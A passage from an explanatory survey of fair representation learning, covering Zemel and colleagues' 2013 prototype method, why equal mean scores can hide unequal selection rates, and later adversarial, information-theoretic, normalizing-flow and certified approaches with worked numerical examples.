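$$L_y = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, y_n \log R_n + (1 - y_n) \log(1 - R_n) \,\big].$$

She contributes 0.30 if she repays and 1.34 if she defaults, because a score of 0.74 is further from 0 than from 1.

The parity and reconstruction losses can conflict. For example, accurately reconstructing whether someone in Adult is a "Husband" preserves information about sex. Zemel and colleagues fixed the reconstruction weight at 0.01. They tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for the other two weights, and also tried 0 for the parity weight. Taken literally, their formulas make $L_x$ and $L_y$ grow with the number of people, while $L_z$ can never exceed 2, so the parity loss would hardly matter on a large dataset even with a weight of 10.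 They presumably averaged $L_x$ and $L_y$ over people.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, object that accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness are too many goals for one representation to reconcile. Their method also uses prototypes, but drops the parity loss and instead penalises changes in the distances between people. A developer who needs parity would have to adjust the scores afterwards.

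### A distance that can depend on the group

Not all features matter equally for the prediction, so the method learns a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature $i$:

$$d(x_n, v_k) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, (x_{n,i} - v_{k,i})^2.$$

In the example, both weights were 1. If the weight on income rises to 3, the applicant's distance from prototype 1 stays at 1, because their incomes match, but her distance from prototype 2 rises to 4. Her probability for prototype 1 then rises from 0.73 to 0.95, and her score from 0.74 to 0.87.

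In the full version of the method, each group has its own set of weights, so the same subject can count differently in each group. This addresses a problem that Dwork and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary society. In one group, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance. In the other group, the reverse is true. An organisation that looks for talent by selecting economists, without considering group membership, will select the less talented people from one group.

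On the Adult dataset, Zemel and colleagues found that the weights for men and women differed most on whether a person had never married, with the larger weight for women. Because the weights are separate, the full method is attribute-aware, meaning that it needs a person's sex to score them. It can therefore treat two people differently when they differ only in group membership. For example, if the income weight were 1 for women and 3 for men, a woman and a man with the same features $(1, 0)$ would get scores of 0.74 and 0.87.

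### Why researchers classify the method differently

The method outputs a new version of the data, which suggests that it is a form of pre-processing. *AI Fairness 360* (2018) describes a software toolkit that includes the 2013 method among its pre-processing algorithms, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* describes fair representation learning as a way of de-biasing data.

But the same training run produces both the prototypes and their values $w_k$, and the prediction loss affects where the prototypes go. This looks more like in-processing. Zemel and colleagues compare their method to earlier ones that add a fairness penalty when training a classifier. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021), a survey of in-processing, includes methods that remove bias from representations and calls them "implicit" mitigation.

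Both labels can be right, depending on how the developer uses the result. A developer who keeps $M$, discards the values $w_k$ and trains a new model is using the method as pre-processing, while one who uses the scores $R$ directly has trained a predictor with a fairness penalty. Even in the first case, learning the representation requires an outcome $Y$, and Lahoti and colleagues criticise the representation for being tied to one prediction task and one protected group.

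### Experiments on three datasets

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on German Credit (1,000 people, with age as the protected attribute), Adult (45,222 people, with sex as the protected attribute) and Health (147,473 patients, from the Heritage Health Prize, a public competition). The Health task was to predict whether a patient would spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the groups were people over 65 and everyone else.

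Zemel et al. compared their method with three others. The first was ordinary logistic regression. The second was fair naive Bayes, which changes some training labels until both groups have the same share of positive outcomes, then trains a simple probabilistic classifier on the relabeled data. The third was logistic regression with a penalty on the information its predictions contain about the group.

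Their measure of accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} |y_n - R_n|,$$

and their measure of discrimination is the absolute difference between the groups' mean scores. Neither formula contains a threshold. They describe a lender who holds a lottery, approving each applicant with probability $R_n$. The first is then the expected share of correct decisions, and the second is the expected gap in approval rates. A lender who applies a threshold can get very different results. If everyone has a score of 0.8 and 80% repay, a threshold of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 80%, but the formula gives only 68%.

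Zemel and colleagues chose each method's settings on separate validation data, once to minimise discrimination and once to maximise accuracy minus discrimination. They report that their method reduced discrimination to very low levels on all three datasets with either choice of settings, while keeping accuracy "fairly high". Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but left much more discrimination on Health. Penalised logistic regression was steadier but didn't match the new method overall.

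They also measured consistency, which compares each person's score with the average score of the people with the most similar features. It equals 1 if there is no difference. When they chose settings for low discrimination, their method was the most consistent on every dataset. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a useless model that gives everyone the same score also has perfect consistency and no discrimination, and only accuracy can distinguish it from a good fair model.

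The 2013 method appeared less accurate in a later replication. Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, reran it on the same datasets and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. They compared it with their own method, a small neural network that first imitates past decisions and then learns a correction to remove the gap between groups.

| Dataset | Accuracy, 2013 method | Accuracy, new method | Gap in means, 2013 method | Gap in means, new method |
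|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 59.4% | 65.7% | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Adult | 65.5% | 76.7% | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Health | 69.0% | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.003 |

About three quarters of people in Adult earn less than 50,000 dollars, so giving everyone a score of 0 would be about 75% accurate, with no discrimination. In German Credit, 70% of people have good credit, so a score of 1 for everyone would be 70% accurate. The 2013 method is less accurate than these constant scores on both datasets. Part of the reason is that the accuracy formula penalises every score between 0 and 1. A score with low accuracy by this formula might still rank applicants well. But the new method, measured by the same formula, was clearly more accurate at a similar level of discrimination. Ravishankar and colleagues had an interest in showing this, though they also checked that their version of the 2013 method reproduced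 the published results on Adult and German Credit.

They also noticed that the 2013 method greatly raised many individual probabilities and greatly lowered others within the same group. Their own method mostly moved one group's probabilities towards the other's. High consistency doesn't rule out such changes, because it compares a person's score with their neighbours' scores, not with the score that person would otherwise have had.

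Zemel and colleagues then tested whether the representation still revealed the group. They trained a probe, a classifier that predicts $A$ from $M$, using the weighted sum

$$\hat a_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{n,k}\, u_k,$$

where the training of the probe chooses the numbers $u_k$. On all three datasets, its accuracy was much closer to 50% than that of a linear classifier trained on the original features without $A$. They also compared the groups' average probabilities for each prototype. On Adult, the largest gap for any prototype was only 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar results. They concluded that the representation had essentially forgotten the protected attribute.

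### Equal averages can hide unequal scores

Zemel and colleagues prove that if the prototypes satisfy parity ($L_z = 0$), the two groups have the same mean score, which for group $a$ is $\sum_k \bar M_{a,k}\, w_k$. The proof is correct, but equal means don't guarantee equal selection rates.

The paper's equations allow an extreme case. Take two prototypes with values $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, and suppose that people have these representations:

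| Group $A$ | Share of group | $M$ | Score $R$ | Selected at $t = 0.4$ | Selected at $t = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 1 | half | (1, 0) | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | half | (0, 1) | 1 | yes | yes |

The average of $M$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both groups, so the parity loss is zero. The mean score is 0.5 in both groups, so the measured discrimination is also zero. But at $t = 0.6$ the lender selects nobody from group 0 and half of group 1. At $t = 0.4$ it selects everybody from group 0 and half of group 1. The gap in selection rates is 50 percentage points at every threshold between 0 and 1.

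The softmax never produces exactly 0 or 1, but it can come close. Suppose there is one feature with weight $\alpha = 1$, and the prototypes are at $-1$ and $1$. Everyone in group 0 has $x = 0$, while half of group 1 has $x = -1$ and half has $x = 1$. Then $M$ is still $(0.5, 0.5)$ for everyone in group 0, and either $(0.98, 0.02)$ or $(0.02, 0.98)$ in group 1. The group averages still match exactly, and the selection rates at 0.4 and 0.6 are the same as before.

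The other two losses would not move training away from this solution either. The reconstructed features are 0 in group 0 and about $\pm 0.96$ in group 1, which is almost perfect. The scores also predict repayment almost as well as the features allow if half of group 0 repays, and in group 1 everyone with $x = 1$ repays and nobody with $x = -1$ does. All three losses are then close to their minimum, so changing their weights would not help.

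Real groups rarely differ this neatly, but the problem also occurs with real data. The penalty that Han and colleagues tested nearly closed the gap in mean scores, but not the gaps at individual thresholds.

### Why the probe did not detect this

The 2013 probe is linear in $M$, and a linear probe trained by least squares can only use correlations between $A$ and the entries of $M$. If a share $p$ of people belong to group 1, the covariance between $A$ and the $k$th entry is

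$$\operatorname{Cov}(A, M_k) = p(1-p)\,(\bar M_{1,k} - \bar M_{0,k}).$$

When $L_z = 0$, this is zero for every prototype, so the probe can do no better than predict $p$ for everyone, whatever else $M$ reveals. In the example with equal-sized groups, it gives everyone a 50% probability of belonging to group 1. But a simple non-linear rule identifies everyone's group: anyone whose first entry is between 0.25 and 0.75 belongs to group 0, and everyone else belongs to group 1.

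The probe's accuracy measure, $1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n |a_n - \hat a_n|$, has the same limitation. For predictions between 0 and 1, each person's error is $\hat a_n$ in group 0 and $1 - \hat a_n$ in group 1, so the total depends only on the mean prediction in each group. These means are equal when $L_z = 0$.

The gap of 0.0027 on Adult is also a difference between averages of $M$, so all this evidence confirms that training reduced the parity loss but doesn't show that $M$ hides the group. *The Prototype Fairness Illusion*, a self-published preprint, tested an adapted version of the method on photographs of faces and found that the protected attribute remained about 93% predictable, whatever the settings.

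Zemel and colleagues hoped that any classification algorithm would become fair when applied to the representation. But in the example, a lender who receives $M$ could use the non-linear rule to give loans to everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0.

### Drawing a prototype instead of averaging

The system restores parity at every threshold if it draws one prototype $Z$ for each person, with the probabilities in $M$, and passes on only the result. A random member of group $a$ gets prototype $k$ with probability $\bar M_{a,k}$. If $L_z = 0$, these probabilities are the same in both groups, so $Z \perp A$, and any score computed from $Z$ alone is independent of the group. In the example, everyone in group 0 is equally likely to score 0 or 1. The lender then selects half of each group on average at every threshold from 0 up to 1.

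When prototypes are drawn, the gap in expected selection rates can't exceed $L_z/2$ at any threshold, because the prototypes more common in group 0 and those more common in group 1 each account for half of $L_z$. On Adult, no prototype had a gap above 0.0027, so the gap in expected selection rates would be at most 1.4 percentage points with 10 prototypes and 4.1 with 30. These numbers don't provide the same limit when the threshold is applied to averaged scores.

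Dwork and colleagues defined parity over random draws. The 2013 paper kept their definition but computed scores from averages, which removed the guarantee for thresholds. Its experimental results still apply if the lender uses the drawn prototype's value $w_Z$ as the score. The expected value of $w_Z$ is exactly $R_n$, so the formulas for accuracy and discrimination give the same results in expectation.

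Randomness can even improve accuracy when a rule must satisfy demographic parity exactly. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example with two groups of equal size. Everyone in the first group has the same features, and three quarters of them have the positive outcome. Half of the second group also has these features, and half of those people have the positive outcome. Nobody else in the second group does. Without randomness, the only rules that satisfy parity select everybody or nobody, and each is wrong half the time. A rule that selects a random half of the first group and everyone in the second group with the shared features also satisfies parity, but is wrong only 37.5% of the time.

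The random draw can give identical people different results. In the two-prototype example, everyone in group 0 has the same features, yet half of them get a score of 1 and half get 0. This is compatible with individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues define it, since identical people have identical chances, but a refused applicant may not find that convincing. Agarwal and Deshpande also point out that the same person could get inconsistent decisions by applying twice. To prevent this, the system would have to draw once per applicant and store the result. Storing it would also be necessary because a lender who could request many draws for the same applicant could estimate $M$ from their frequencies, and with it whatever $M$ reveals about the group.

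To avoid assigning people to prototypes at random, a developer has to match more than the groups' averages. According to Pitassi and Zemel, their research group's next method, the variational fair autoencoder, replaces the prototypes with a continuous $Z$ and also matches higher-order moments, such as the spread of $Z$ within each group.

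## How do later methods hide group membership, and what do they guarantee?

Zemel and colleagues could hide group membership by matching $K$ probabilities, because their $Z$ took only $K$ values. Most later methods use a neural network whose output $Z$ is a list of continuous numbers. This describes people in more detail but is much harder to compare between groups. Developers try to give $Z$ the same distribution in both groups, but on real data they usually succeed only partly. A lender therefore needs to know the largest gap in selection rates that the remaining difference could cause. That limit is exactly the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of $Z$, and the methods differ mainly in how close they come to measuring it.

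### How the remaining difference limits every gap

The total variation distance between the two groups' representations is

$$d = \max_B \big| P(Z \in B \mid A = 0) - P(Z \in B \mid A = 1) \big|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all sets of representations. A lender who applies a threshold $t$ to a score $g(Z)$ selects the people whose $Z$ lies in some set $B_t$, so the gap in selection rates at $t$ is one of the differences in this maximum. No score computed from $Z$ alone can have a gap above $d$ at any threshold.

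The same number measures how well an adversary could guess a person's group from $Z$. Suppose the adversary guesses group 1 whenever $Z$ is in $B$. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it gets right in each group, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - P(Z \in B \mid A = 0) + P(Z \in B \mid A = 1)\big].$$

The best possible adversary uses the set $B$ that makes this largest, so its balanced accuracy is $(1+d)/2$.

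Any lending rule can be used to guess people's groups. If a rule selects 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, then guessing "group 1" for everyone it selects and "group 0" for everyone else has a balanced accuracy of 60%. So if no guess based on $Z$ can have a balanced accuracy above 60%, no rule that uses only $Z$ can have a gap in selection rates above 20 percentage points. Madras, Creager and colleagues prove the bound this way in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). In *FARE* (2022), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues about the four-fifths rule.

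For example, suppose $Z$ is a single number with three possible values:

| $Z$ | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 40% |
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% |

The best adversary guesses group 0 for people with $Z = 0$ and group 1 for everyone else. It guesses correctly for 80% of each group, so $d = 2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. A lender can reach this limit by giving a score of 0.7 to people with $Z = 0$ and 0.3 to everyone else. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender selects 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a gap of 0.6.

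Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If only a tenth of people belonged to group 1, the most accurate guess would be group 0 for everybody, whatever their $Z$. Because using $Z$ couldn't improve on that guess's 90% accuracy, $Z$ would seem to contain no information about group membership, but the lender's gap would still be 60 points.

### Matching distributions with a kernel

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, start from a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a person's features and group into a normal distribution $q(z \mid x, a)$ and draws $Z$ from it. The decoder tries to reconstruct the features from $Z$ and the group. For each person, training maximises

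$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z, a)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, a)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls everyone's $Z$ towards the same standard normal distribution $p(z)$. Because the decoder receives group membership separately, $Z$ doesn't need to contain it.

If the outcome $Y$ is correlated with $A$, this training can remove what predicts $Y$ as well. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a part that predicts $Y$, but information about $A$ can then leak back into $Z$ through the correlation. They counter this with a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy. A kernel $k(z, z')$ measures how similar two representations are, for example $k(z, z') = e^{-c\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}$. If $\bar k_{ab}$ is the average similarity between a member of group $a$ and a member of group $b$, the penalty is

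$$\bar k_{00} + \bar k_{11} - 2\,\bar k_{01}.$$

It is positive if people resemble members of their own group more than members of the other group. With this kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the three-value example, both groups have an average $Z$ of 0, so comparing averages would miss the difference. With $c = 1$, the penalty is 0.28, which shows the difference. With $c = 0.01$, the kernel treats all three values as nearly the same, and the penalty falls to 0.0001, although a lender can still create a gap of 60 points. A small penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap. The guarantee is exact only when the penalty is zero, and a developer who trains on a finite sample has to test the result empirically.

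### One update of adversarial training

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, took the route that Zemel and colleagues had abandoned as unstable, and trained the encoder against an adversary. Madras and colleagues later refined the method. Leaving out an optional decoder, its objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \max_h\ \ L(g(Z), Y) + \gamma\, S(h(Z), A),$$

where $f$ is the encoder that produces $Z$, $g$ is the predictor, $h$ is the adversary, $L$ is the prediction loss, $S$ is the adversary's success and $\gamma$ sets the price of unfairness. In the version by Madras and colleagues, $S$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so its highest possible value is $d$. Edwards and Storkey use the adversary's log-loss instead, which Madras and colleagues found could misdirect the adversary when one group is much larger than the other.

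One round of training has three steps:

1. The encoder computes $Z$ for a small batch of people. The predictor turns each $Z$ into a score, and the adversary guesses each person's group.
2. With the adversary fixed, training adjusts the encoder and predictor slightly to reduce the whole sum.
3. With the encoder and predictor fixed, training adjusts the adversary slightly to increase $S$.

Suppose the prediction loss on a batch is 0.50 and the adversary's success is 0.30. A small change to the encoder would reduce the success to 0.20 but raise the prediction loss to 0.55. If $\gamma = 1$, the prediction loss plus $\gamma$ times the adversary's success falls from 0.80 to 0.75, so the change is worthwhile. If $\gamma = 0.2$, the sum rises from 0.56 to 0.59, so the change is not worthwhile.

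Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells representations to some vendors who care only about accuracy and others who want to discriminate. During training, the predictor represents the first kind of vendor and the adversary represents the second. If vendors who try to discriminate can't create a large gap between groups, vendors who care only about accuracy can't create one by accident.

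This argument requires the adversary to take $Z$ itself as input. An adversary given only the predictor's yes-or-no decisions could at best measure the parity gap in those decisions. Training against it would penalise the gap at a single threshold, so another vendor's classifier trained on $Z$ could still be unfair.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on Adult by training separate encoders for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. They then froze each encoder and trained new classifiers on $Z$ without any fairness step. When they required a small gap on one criterion, the encoder trained for that criterion tended to give the best accuracy. When they allowed larger gaps, the results were uneven, which they attribute to unstable training.

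### Why a weak adversary proves nothing

The bound on the parity gap uses the best possible adversary. Any particular adversary's success is only a lower bound on $d$, so reducing it to zero doesn't show that $d$ is small.

In the three-value example with equal-sized groups, the average $Z$ is the same in both groups, so a logistic regression on $Z$ would fail as an adversary for the same reason as the 2013 linear probe. It would do no better than chance and give the encoder no training signal to remove the remaining group information. Adding $Z^2$ as an input would let the same adversary separate $Z = 0$ from the other two values and reach a balanced accuracy of 80%.

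A large neural network can represent this rule, but training may not find it. Edwards and Storkey say it is unrealistic to expect the adversary to reach its optimum in every round. They also say the two sides are hard to balance, because the encoder gets only weak signals for improvement from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too bad. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a limit such as 90%, and pausing the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below a limit such as 60%.

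*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) shows that adversarial training can fail to hide group membership. In a synthetic dataset with two features, multiplying one group's features by −1 hides the group completely and still allows almost perfect prediction, but adversarial training from 100 random starting points rarely found a representation that hid the group. On the Adult dataset, a method called MaxEnt-ARL trained a representation until its own adversary was only 50% accurate, yet a new adversary with a simple preprocessing step identified people's sex from that representation with 85% accuracy.

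*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) is more optimistic about the approach, but it too warns that the result depends on the adversary's strength. It suggests training against several adversaries of increasing complexity, which would make failure less likely but would still not put an upper limit on $d$.

### Limiting the information about the group

Another family of methods limits the mutual information $I(Z; A)$, which measures how much learning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. It is zero exactly when $Z \perp A$. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that limiting it also limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses only $Z$. For two groups of equal size, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives the simple version

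$$\text{gap} \le d \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z; A)},$$

with information measured in nats. In the three-value example, $I(Z; A)$ is 0.193, which limits the gap to 62 points, close to the true maximum of 60.

The limit on $I(Z; A)$ has to be very strict to be useful. With two equally large groups, $I(Z; A)$ is 0.69 nats when $Z$ fully reveals a person's group. Reducing it to 0.005 nats removes more than 99% of that, but still allows a gap of about 10 points in selection rates, such as selecting 45% of one group and 55% of the other.

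*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) lets the developer choose the limit directly. The encoder keeps as much information about $X$ as possible, given $A$, subject to $I(Z; A) < \epsilon$. The paper shows that several earlier methods, including those of Zemel and colleagues, Edwards and Storkey, and Madras and colleagues, approximately solve the same problem with fixed weights instead of a limit. Since nobody can compute $I(Z; A)$ directly for a neural network, the paper offers two substitutes.

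The first substitute limits how far each person's distribution of $Z$ can be from a fixed distribution. This always limits $I(Z; A)$, but it also limits all other information in $Z$. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points this way, a developer would have to limit $Z$ to 0.005 nats of information about anything, which would make it nearly useless. The second substitute uses an adversary and removes less of the other information, but it is valid only if the adversary is optimal.

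Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, found a bound that needs no adversary. Their encoder reads only $X$, so once $X$ is known, $Z$ depends on nothing but random noise. It follows that

$$I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) - I(Z; X \mid A).$$

The training objective penalises all the information that $Z$ contains about a person's features, but rewards information that helps a decoder that is also given the person's group. Information that only reveals the group adds to the penalty without helping the decoder, so the objective favours removing it.

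Their bound on $I(Z; A)$ includes an unknown constant, the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. Training can reduce the bound without this constant, but a developer can't calculate the bound's value and use it as a guarantee. In a test on Adult, an adversary predicted sex with 77.6% accuracy from their representation and 88.2% from the variational fair autoencoder's. Both representations predicted income with 84.2% accuracy. Always guessing the more common sex would be 67.5% accurate, so the new representation still revealed a good deal about sex.

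Gupta and colleagues address a conflict between predicting $Y$ and hiding $A$. If $Y$ is correlated with $A$, training $Z$ to predict $Y$ also encourages it to contain information about $A$. They therefore reward only the information about $Y$ that $Z$ adds to what $A$ already provides. But some of this information may be useful only in combination with $A$, which the final classifier doesn't have.

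These information bounds would protect against every classifier if developers knew the true value of $I(Z; A)$, but in practice developers minimise estimates and approximations of it. Jovanović and colleagues argue that such methods therefore provide no strict certificate, and the evidence for a particular trained encoder is empirical.

### Calculating the best adversary with normalizing flows

A developer who knew the distribution of $Z$ in each group would not need to train an adversary, because the best adversary guesses the group in which the observed $Z$ is more common. Calculating these distributions is infeasible with an ordinary neural network because many inputs can lead to the same $Z$.

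Balunović and colleagues avoid the problem with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can be run backwards. They train a separate flow $f_a$ for each group. If $p_a$ is the density of the features in group $a$, the density of the representation is

$$p_{Z,a}(z) = p_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around $z$. Ranking incomes within each group is a simple example of such a transformation. The flows transform several features at once in a similar way, though training usually leaves some difference between the groups.

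Because $d$ does not change smoothly as the flows change, Balunović and colleagues instead train the flows to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, the measure that Chen and Wu applied to scores. The sum of the two divergences is at least $4d^2$, so a small sum guarantees a small $d$. After training, they estimate $d$ from a sample of people and add a margin for sampling error.

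For categorical data, the method calculates the best invertible match between groups without training a network. It ranks each group's combinations of features from rarest to most common, then pairs the combinations that have the same rank. This can pair likely repayers with likely defaulters, so a second version matches combinations separately within each predicted outcome.

The guarantee holds exactly only for the feature densities $p_0$ and $p_1$ that the developer supplies, and these are normally estimates. If each estimate is within a total variation distance of $\epsilon/2$ of the true density, the true $d$ is at most $\epsilon$ above the calculated value. But $\epsilon$ is usually unknown. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could set rules for how companies estimate the densities.

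The estimates worked well in experiments. On Adult, the calculated limit on any adversary's accuracy was 61.1%, which corresponds to a parity gap of at most 22 points. A trained adversary reached 59.6%. Accuracy in predicting income was 84.4%, about 1.5 points lower than for three adversarial methods. On the Health data, the flows reduced a classifier's parity gap from 39 points to 8 and lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points.

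### Certificates from a finite representation

Jovanović and colleagues say a useful certificate should limit the gap of any classifier, with a stated probability, using the data a company has and without assumptions about how features are distributed. The limit should also be below 100 points on real datasets. The flows don't meet this standard because of their density estimates.

Their own method, FARE, returns to a $Z$ with a small number of possible values, which they call cells. Unlike the 2013 method, which spreads a person over several prototypes, it assigns each person to exactly one cell. A decision tree makes the assignment by asking a series of questions about the person's features. When the tree chooses a question, it minimises

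$$(1-w)\,G_Y + w\,(0.5 - G_A).$$

Here $G_Y = 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive outcomes in a cell, and $G_A$ applies the same formula to the share of one group. The first term favours cells in which most people have the same outcome, and the second favours cells that mix the groups. In one tree with six cells, one cell contained everyone over 24 who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science.

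With a finite number of cells, the best adversary's balanced accuracy is a simple sum. If $p_i$ is the share of all people in cell $i$, $s_{ia}$ is the share of that cell who belong to group $a$, and $m_a$ is the group's share of the population, it equals

$$\sum_i p_i \max\left(\frac{s_{i0}}{2m_0}, \frac{s_{i1}}{2m_1}\right).$$

None of these shares is known exactly, so the certificate replaces them with cautious estimates:

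1. The training data give an upper confidence limit for $1/(2m_0)$ and $1/(2m_1)$.
2. A second set of people, whom the tree did not see in training, gives an upper limit for each group's share of each cell. Combining it with the first step gives a limit $t_i$ on the term inside the maximum.
3. A third set gives the average of $t_i$ over people. Adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper limit $U$ on the whole sum.

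The certificate is $2U - 1$. The three steps together have at most a 5% chance of producing a number that is too low.

In the three-value example, each cell is 80% one group if the two groups are equally large. With about 100 people per cell, the upper limit on an observed share of 80% is roughly 88%. The certificate would then be $2 \times 0.88 - 1 = 76$ points. With 10,000 people per cell, the limit would be about 81% and the certificate 62 points, close to the true value of 60.

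Jovanović and colleagues tested one encoder for the Health data. A neural network trained on its output was 79.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate's upper limit on the gap was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every gap stayed below 39.1 points. The limit also applies to classifiers and thresholds that nobody has tried, though a company might find 39 points too weak to be useful. Certificates were tighter on US-wide census data, with 1.4 million training records, than on the California data alone, with 166,000.

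Grouping people into cells loses some detail, and the most accurate FARE representations were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the original features. The choice of cells also matters. Jovanović and colleagues calculated valid certificates for an encoder that clusters similar people, but its gaps and certificates were much worse than the tree's.

### Which encoders read the protected attribute

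An encoder that reads $A$ can transform each group separately, as in the income-rank example. But the developer then needs to know every new person's group, and Moyer and colleagues point out that learning it can be expensive, impossible or legally inadvisable. All the methods below use $A$ during training.

| Method | Encoder reads $A$ for a new person | Guarantee for any classifier on $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
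| Louizos and colleagues | Yes | Exact at zero discrepancy with unlimited data, otherwise empirical |
| Edwards and Storkey | No | Empirical |
| Madras and colleagues | Yes, in the Adult experiments | Empirical unless the adversary is optimal |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | One valid but loose limit, one that needs an optimal adversary |
| Moyer and colleagues | No | Empirical, because the bound has an unknown constant |
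| Balunović and colleagues | Yes, with one encoder per group | Exact for the supplied densities |
| Jovanović and colleagues | No | Statistical, with 95% confidence |

### Matching people with the same outcome

For equalized odds, the target is $Z \perp A \mid Y$. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) calls this class-conditional invariance, as opposed to the marginal invariance $Z \perp A$. Let $d_1$ be the total variation distance between the two groups' representations among repayers, and $d_0$ the distance among defaulters. By the same argument as before, at every threshold $d_1$ limits the gap in true positive rates and $d_0$ limits the gap in false positive rates.

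Madras and colleagues adapt adversarial training by giving the adversary $Y$ as well as $Z$. Suppose 35% of group 0 and 65% of group 1 repay, and $Z$ predicts repayment perfectly. This $Z$ satisfies equalized odds, but an adversary without $Y$ could still use it to guess people's groups with a balanced accuracy of 65%, so training would push the encoder to make $Z$ less predictive of repayment. An adversary with $Y$ gains no further information about group from $Z$, so training would leave $Z$ unchanged. The method uses $Y$ only in training, so the encoder can still process applicants whose outcomes are unknown.

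A class-conditional guarantee limits the parity gap only loosely. If $d_0 = d_1 = 0$, the gap in selection rates is

$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \times |\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}|.$$

FARE can also certify equalized odds. Jovanović and colleagues run the procedure once on people with $Y = 1$ and once on people with $Y = 0$, and allow each run half of the total error probability. On the Health data, these certificates became much looser as accuracy increased.

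### Newer methods with narrower guarantees

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) guarantee exact fairness for some classifiers instead of approximate fairness for all of them. They argue that making every possible classifier fair would force the groups' data to be nearly identical, which they consider absurd. Their guarantee covers only classifiers that use each person's group and are optimal for some combination of error costs. Each combination of costs implies a threshold on the probability of repayment, so the guarantee still covers every threshold.

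They call a distribution of data ideal if all these classifiers are exactly fair on it, and they look for the ideal distribution closest to the original data. For a single feature that is normally distributed among repayers and defaulters in each group, with means $\mu_{ya}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{ya}$, a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if

$$\frac{\mu_{1a} - \mu_{0a}}{\sigma_{1a}}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_{1a}}{\sigma_{0a}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_a$$

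are the same in both groups. The same conditions also guarantee demographic parity and equalized odds.

For example, suppose half of each group repays. In group 0, repayers earn 60,000 dollars on average and defaulters 40,000, each with a standard deviation of 10,000. In group 1, the averages are 60,000 and 50,000, each with a standard deviation of 5,000. All three conditions hold. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best cut-offs are 50,000 dollars in group 0 and 55,000 in group 1, and the lender selects 84% of repayers and 16% of defaulters in each group. But a lender who used 55,000 for everyone would select only 69% of repayers in group 0. The guarantee depends on the lender using group membership to set the cut-offs, and income still reveals a lot about which group a person belongs to.

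Changing people's features can't make base rates equal, so the third condition requires reweighting the data as well. The method also assumes that features follow a known type of distribution, such as the normal. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless applied it to the internal representations of large language models and reduced bias in predictions of people's occupations from short biographies.

*FairProp* (2026) adds a step to graph neural networks, which combine each person's features with those of people they are connected to, for example in a social network. The step shifts the representations so that both groups have exactly the same average. On four benchmarks, this shrank the parity gap by a factor of 5 to 33 and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%. Like the parity loss of 2013, the guarantee covers only averages, so the smaller parity gaps are an empirical result.

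## Is group membership really gone from a learned representation?

For most of these methods, the evidence that $Z$ hides the group is that an adversary or probe failed to find it. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) criticised this kind of evidence because it shows only that one particular learner was not unfair. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues proved that a large class of neural networks can't remove any information about the group. They then trained much stronger probes on the representations from eight methods. For half of the methods, the probes still found the group, although all eight made about equally fair decisions.

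### One-to-one encoders keep all the information

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights $W$, adds constants $b$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to every resulting number:

$$Z^{i} = \sigma(W^{i} Z^{i-1} + b^{i}), \qquad Z^{0} = X.$$

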